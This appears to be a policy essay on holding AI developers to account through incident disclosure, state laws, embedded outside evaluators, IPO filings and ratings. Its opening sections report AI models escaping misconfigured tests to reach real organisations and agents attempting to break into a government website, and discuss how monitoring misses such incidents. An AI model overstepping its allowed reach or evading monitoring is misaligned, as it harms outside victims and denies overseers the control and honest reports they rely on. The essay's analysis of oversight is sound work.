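Better monitoring explains some of the four cases better than others. It explains Anthropic's best, though Anthropic's monitoring missed the incidents at the time and the company found them only by looking back. It explains OpenAI's poorly, because the victim detected the intrusion before OpenAI announced it. Google's incidents happened in May, and the public learned of them in September, after a newspaper had asked. Google may have known for months or for days, but it deserves little credit for openness either way.

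Both explanations can be true. Closer testing and monitoring probably explain much of why the reported incidents came from highly graded companies, but not why the companies' precautions failed or why a victim and a newspaper had to play such a large part.

Companies' own accounts of what caused an incident also need checking. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back, and Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. A misconfigured test explains how a model could reach a real organisation, but not what the model was trying to do there or why nobody stopped it.

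After incidents, some companies did more than their documents required. Anthropic's policy promises a delay only under conditions that concern its competitors. In November, Amodei nevertheless delayed training the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said he would extend the delay if progress was too slow. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Someone who had read only the two frameworks would probably not have predicted either decision.

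### Data that could separate the two explanations

The number of incidents a company discloses depends on how many tests it runs, how often its models get out, and how many of those cases it finds and reports. Harrow and Pell show how far the disclosed number can stray from the true one:

| | Harrow | Pell |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents per 100,000 runs | 2 | 10 |
| Actual incidents | 4 | 5 |
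| Share found and disclosed | 100% | 20% |
| **Disclosed incidents** | **4** | **1** |

Harrow appears to have four times as many incidents as Pell, although Pell's models get out five times as often per run.

To compare real companies, outsiders would first need to know how many runs each had done. Anthropic has reported three affected organisations in 141,000 runs, or one for every 47,000. That rate means little until other companies publish theirs and say how demanding the tests were. Difficulty matters because a thousand attempts at a hard cyber exercise give a model more chances to do damage than a million questions about history.

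The share of incidents that a company finds is harder to measure, but an outsider with access to its records could estimate it. Suppose Harrow searches its logs and finds six incidents. An outside team searches the same logs independently and finds four, three of which are on Harrow's list. The outside team found half of Harrow's six, which suggests that it finds about half of all incidents. The total would then be about eight, and Harrow would have found about three quarters of them. With such small numbers the estimate is very rough, and the estimated total will be too low if both teams miss the same well-hidden cases. The outside team could also plant fake incidents in the logs and see how many Harrow's monitoring catches.

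This kind of access has some precedent. KTVU reports that METR has worked under contract to review Anthropic's internal data and interview its staff, although it was estimating how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A similar review of incidents would have to include some companies with low grades. If highly graded companies had fewer incidents per run than the others, with similar models and tests, their grades would reflect a real difference, and their long lists of disclosures would mostly show that they look harder for incidents. If their rate was just as high or higher, their better documents would seem to have had little effect.

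For each incident, a company could also publish when it happened, when staff noticed it and when they told the victim. These dates would show, for example, whether Google noticed its incidents in May and was slow to disclose them, or noticed them only in September because its monitoring was poor. The two problems need different remedies. The company could also say which of its written rules applied to the test and whether staff had followed them. Anthropic could add this question to its regular outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

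Some incidents will remain hard to attribute to any company. In September, AI agents tried to break into a Canadian government website. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that the attempts resembled earlier activity it had traced to OpenAI's agents, but it would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. If OpenAI keeps thorough records of what its agents do, it could probably determine whether they were responsible.

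## Whether comparisons hold companies to account: law, audits and markets

A newspaper or campaign group that finds a company's safety work inadequate can publish its findings, but it cannot fine the company, force it to open its records or take away its customers, so other groups have to apply that pressure. Attorneys general can act under new state laws, outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and since November investors have been able to sell Anthropic's shares if they dislike the findings.

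### What the laws require

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Large developers of these models must write, publish and carry out a safety framework. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. The California Legislature writes in *California SB 53* (2025) that it wants more transparency, but that collective safety will also depend on developers taking due care.

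New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the reports, companies must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part, so readers will at least be able to compare companies on those two points. The governor signed the final version of the act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amodei counts Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass.

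The European Union's Code of Practice relies less on public scrutiny. Companies that sign it give the European Commission's AI Office their full frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models. They publish summaries only where these help to assess or limit the risks. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds companies either way, and following the code is one way to show that they comply with the Act.

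| | What the public sees | What goes to officials | Who can act | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; a report with each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Framework; a report with each new model | Incident reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
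| EU, code and AI Act | Summaries, where needed | Full framework and model reports | European Commission | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. California's bill originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or about 80 minutes of revenue. The European maximum of three per cent of revenue is larger, and would be $138 million based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion.

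In both states, public officials hold the power to penalise a company. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which is not a legal authority, notes that private citizens can't sue under New York's law. The law firm Steptoe explains that California lets employees sue a company that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, but lawmakers removed contractors from these protections. A campaign group that catches a company breaking its own framework therefore has to persuade an attorney general to act, much as Bovens's ombudsman depends on somebody with more power.

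Some of the most useful evidence will not be public. California's lawmakers dropped a requirement that companies publish risk assessments for models they use internally, according to a California legislative analysis. Companies instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential. Lawmakers also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so companies need not report near misses in those categories. They also exempted false or misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

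New York's office can't penalise anyone before January. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, but it enforces federal law, not the state laws on safety frameworks.

### How a law can penalise the company that promised more

California's law covers both of the invented companies, Harrow and Pell, but their frameworks still differ. Harrow's commits it to hold back a dangerous model until outside testers have spent a month trying to bypass its safeguards, while Pell's allows it to consult testers "where appropriate".

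Harrow releases its next model after three weeks of testing, because the testers have found nothing and a rival is about to launch. Pell releases a similar model without consulting anyone. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from Harrow for departing from its framework, but nothing from Pell for releasing without consultation, because Pell's framework allows it. Harrow's model still had three more weeks of outside testing than Pell's.

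Harrow's lawyers will probably suggest that it copy Pell's wording next year. A scorer like SaferAI would then lower Harrow's marks, so ratings and the law give Harrow opposite incentives. Which is stronger depends on how the expected fine compares with the value of a good reputation. If Harrow thinks it has a 10% chance of missing its own deadline, the expected fine is at most $100,000, and it might willingly pay that to be known as the careful company. But a fine that doesn't discourage companies from making strict promises won't make them keep those promises either.

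Legislators could avoid this problem by setting minimum precautions for everyone. If the law required a month of outside testing, Pell would break it by doing none, whatever its framework allowed. But a month might be the wrong period, and the right one is hard to know in advance. Amodei makes a similar argument for starting with transparency, saying that rules written too early could impose pointless work and miss the real dangers.

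A company can also choose what to put in the document that the law requires it to follow. Anthropic (2026) lists its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework separately. If Anthropic departed from the policy but not from the compliance framework, the attorney general would probably have no case under the duty to follow one's own framework. She might still have one if Anthropic had misled the public about what it was doing.

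### Do the laws require figures on safety resources?

Neither California nor New York requires a company to disclose how many safety staff it has or how much money and compute it devotes to safety. California's law uses compute only to decide which models it covers. Unless its framework promised otherwise, a developer could move every safety researcher to product work without having to report it.

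The EU code goes a little further, because signatories agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks enough staff, money and computing power. The code sets no amount and doesn't require anyone to publish one, but the AI Office could use the provision to ask a company what it has provided. New York's new office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and might be able to ask for such figures too.

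### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access to a company's internal systems and data is comparable to its staff's. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Both companies have since made agreements, on quite different terms.

| Evaluator | Company | Access | Right to publish |
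|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic cannot veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
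| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | At an early stage, and more limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential material to come out, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The Anthropic rows are based on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the last row is based on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz thinks highly of all four evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets what OpenAI decides its project needs rather than an employee's general access.

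METR's terms of access at Anthropic improve on reading published documents. METR's staff could look up how many people work on evaluations or whether a safety team waits weeks for chips. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits, but METR could count staff without them.

Anthropic did not always offer such terms. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The month before, Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the sources' account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October the talks with Anthropic had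 apparently become easier, and a week later Anthropic announced METR's terms.

Under its agreement, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test to meet a launch date. If the logs show no test, Apollo can report that. If the logs are ambiguous and OpenAI declines to confirm her story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, so readers would not learn about the alleged skipped test.

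Outside evaluators also need engineers who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, such fear would make interviews less informative, and interviews are one of the main advantages of working on site.

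Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are a further difficulty. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profits can avoid the conflict by using their own funds, as Anthropic is discussing with some of them, but they then need another source of funding. A company that pays nothing still has influence if it chooses the evaluator, because an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back.

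METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which could make the two companies easier to compare. It could ask them the same questions and publish their answers side by side. But the companies have discussed barring individual evaluators from working at two developers at once, because they fear that evaluators would pass on trade secrets. METR might then need separate teams, each writing about one company and unable to share what it had seen with the other team.

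### The White House accord

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September. Tom's Guide describes it as a commitment to independent external auditors. In CNBC's milder account, President Trump encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

The word "or" allows very different arrangements. A financial auditor examines a company's accounts as a whole against rules the company did not write, while an AI evaluator may test one model for one danger. If Harrow opened all its safety records to an auditor for a year and Pell hired a consultant to test one model for a week, both could claim to have partnered with an outsider.

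OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but worries that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. A company that has made two promises can choose which one to measure itself against, but outsiders who record both can at least point out the difference.

### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026, Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. These statements contain figures that companies otherwise keep private, so readers could reasonably hope for some about safety.

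Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found no figure for spending on safety research in a confidential draft of the filing. Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive", warned that the returns on them were uncertain, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety.

The October version at least gives totals. Mowshowitz reports about 5,300 employees at the end of September and estimates Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic disclosed how many of those employees work mainly on safety, outsiders could calculate a safety share from a total that carries legal liability instead of relying on LinkedIn.

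The filing gives no dollar figure for safety, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, which averages at least $100 million every six months. Anthropic spent more than $7.3 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. If half of that went to research, and 6% of research compute went to safety, as Anthropic measured in one week in July, safety received about $220 million of compute in those six months. Anthropic may therefore be able to reach $1 billion without spending any more than it does now, depending on what counts towards the total.

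Anthropic describes its commitments cautiously. It promises to do its best for humanity, then adds, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It also warns that its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures to keep up, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

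The caution has a legal explanation. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares can sue the company if its registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out something needed to keep the rest from misleading them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, as they generally would if they sued over a later blog post.

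Suppose Harrow writes in its registration statement that outside testers have examined every model it has released, when they missed two. Investors can sue to recover their losses if the shares fall when this comes out, but they have no loss to recover if the shares rise. A person harmed by one of the untested models gets nothing from the suit unless she owned shares.

Pell writes instead that it "values independent testing" and cannot assure investors that its safeguards will work. A court would probably find neither statement specific enough to be false. Securities law therefore gives companies the same incentive to be vague as a duty to follow their own frameworks does, because specific statements are riskier. It still makes a number in a registration statement more trustworthy than the same number in a blog post, so a safety headcount there would be very useful.

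### The Public Benefit Report

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In October it published a 20-page Public Benefit Report with five pillars, the first of which is titled "The technical problems of AI safety are solved".

Davis makes clear in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* that this is an objective, not a claim about the present. In the same autumn, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". An outsider who compared companies by their stated objectives would rank Anthropic very high, but would learn more from Hubinger's assessment.

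The section on safety does include the unflattering admission that Anthropic's safeguards against misuse still block many legitimate researchers, and that checking who they are can take days or weeks. But these problems affect customers. The registration statement describes the dangers to everyone else more openly, probably because leaving out a serious risk could lead to a lawsuit.

Other shareholders can do little about either document by voting, because the founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Under Delaware law, holders of at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares can sue over whether the directors weighed the public purpose properly, but courts tend to leave such balancing to directors.

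### Did investors reward a delay?

Investors can also respond by selling their shares. When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, its shares rose about 7% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise after this costly precaution was consistent with the belief Anthropic stated in its September draft that the market would reward reliable and secure AI.

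One morning's trading is weak evidence. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts doubt them. Investors may have bought because the company seemed to have an exceptionally capable model, and some may have taken the delay as confirmation. The delay was also only six weeks, and a year's delay might have affected the price differently.

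Critics had less influence. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. The sale was still very successful.

### Has comparison changed what companies do?

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute announced that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) rightly calls this a win for transparency, because the companies supplied information that the public had not seen. By the next edition Meta had started answering and xAI had stopped, so the number was still five.

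The wish for a good grade may have brought Meta into the survey, but it was not enough to keep xAI taking part. xAI may have stayed silent on legal advice rather than in response to its grades. SpaceX, which owns xAI, first sold shares to the public in June 2026, around the time the survey closed, and companies in that position often say as little as possible. Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times in October for this reason, citing the rules on public statements before a share sale. As far as anyone can see, xAI lost only a few marks by not answering.

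The Future of Life Institute links companies' fuller frameworks to compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU. Ratings may have shaped what the companies wrote, but the companies would have had to write something anyway. Over the same period, the leading companies weakened their promises to pause, which every scorer of frameworks had treated as important. If ratings were a strong influence, one would expect companies to be least likely to weaken those promises. Perhaps ratings influence companies mainly when a better mark requires little of them, such as filling in a survey.

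Comparing one company's documents over time has had clearer but modest effects. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise to define its next safety level before reaching the current one. Anthropic answered the journalist's questions, called the 2023 text "outdated", and contacted him again after publication to explain what its policy still defined. It did not restore the promise and faced no visible consequence.

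This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of comparison. Laws, incidents, share sales and rivals' announcements also gave companies reasons to change, and scorers compared all the leading developers over the same months. Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA are outside the Future of Life Institute's index, but they make a poor control group because SaferAI scored all three and they differ from OpenAI and xAI in many other ways.

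The publisher of a safety index could test whether the index influences companies by writing 40 new indicators, announcing a random 20 of them a year ahead, and keeping the other 20 secret until grading. If companies then improved by 12 points on the announced indicators and 4 on the secret ones, about 8 points would be due to the announcement, since new laws and incidents should affect both groups equally. The estimate would be rough because there are so few companies. The indicators would also have to cover companies' conduct, because otherwise the experiment would mostly show that companies can tailor their documents to the graders.

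### Can rivalry make companies safer?

Amodei calls his case for rivalry the "race to the top". He argues that if one company shows it can build AI responsibly and still succeed, others will have to copy it, and that they will take far more notice if that company is at the frontier. Mowshowitz reproduces Amodei's list of sacrifices Anthropic made for safety in the past year, including strict safeguards on biology and support for California's law when AI regulation was unpopular.

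The embedded evaluators are good evidence for his view. No law required them, but Anthropic pledged to have them, and within days OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI had also adopted a safety framework within months of Anthropic's first one. In both cases, a public comparison with Anthropic would have been awkward for OpenAI if it had done nothing.

Critics reply that to lead a race to the top, Anthropic must itself compete in the race to build AI. Nathan Calvin's complaints include its compute deals, worth about $500 billion, and its heavy use of AI to speed up AI research. Several prominent safety researchers have left Anthropic, some arguing that it has pushed the whole industry closer to AI that improves itself. Rivals can also copy a weaker promise as easily as a stronger one, and in 2026 several leading companies similarly weakened their commitments on pausing.

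Rivalry seems to work best for precautions that a company can match without falling behind. A company can host six evaluators without delaying a model, but if it pauses alone for a year, it can't count on the others to follow. Amodei seems to accept this distinction, because he now asks lawmakers to limit how fast companies use AI to build its successors. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days by itself.

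### Do ratings reward paperwork or protect big companies?

Critics of ratings fear that companies can score well without being safer. Anthropic, for example, devotes 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250. A scorer who gave marks for disclosing risks would put Anthropic well ahead, but a company with more lawyers can write more pages without making its models any safer.

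Defenders of safety paperwork can argue that it gives evaluators and officials something to check. METR couldn't ask why Anthropic skipped a step if no document had listed the steps. This argument is good when somebody does check, and the new evaluators make it stronger than it was a year ago. It is much weaker for the many companies that no outsider has examined from the inside.

The other suspicion is that big companies like ratings and rules because smaller rivals can't afford to meet them. A start-up of thirty people can't spare staff to write frameworks and host evaluators the way a firm with thousands of employees can. Anthropic anticipated this charge when it donated to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI transparency rules, and argued that effective governance means more scrutiny of companies like itself.

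So far, the state laws apply only to developers of very large models, so a start-up that builds a product on another company's model doesn't have to write a safety framework. California's lawmakers noted that smaller companies' models might one day need legislation of their own.

The suspicion is more serious when it concerns what the big companies ask for next. Anthropic has said that it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. In 2026 it shared a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of those laws. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would replace so much state law, he did not consider it clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei has conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.
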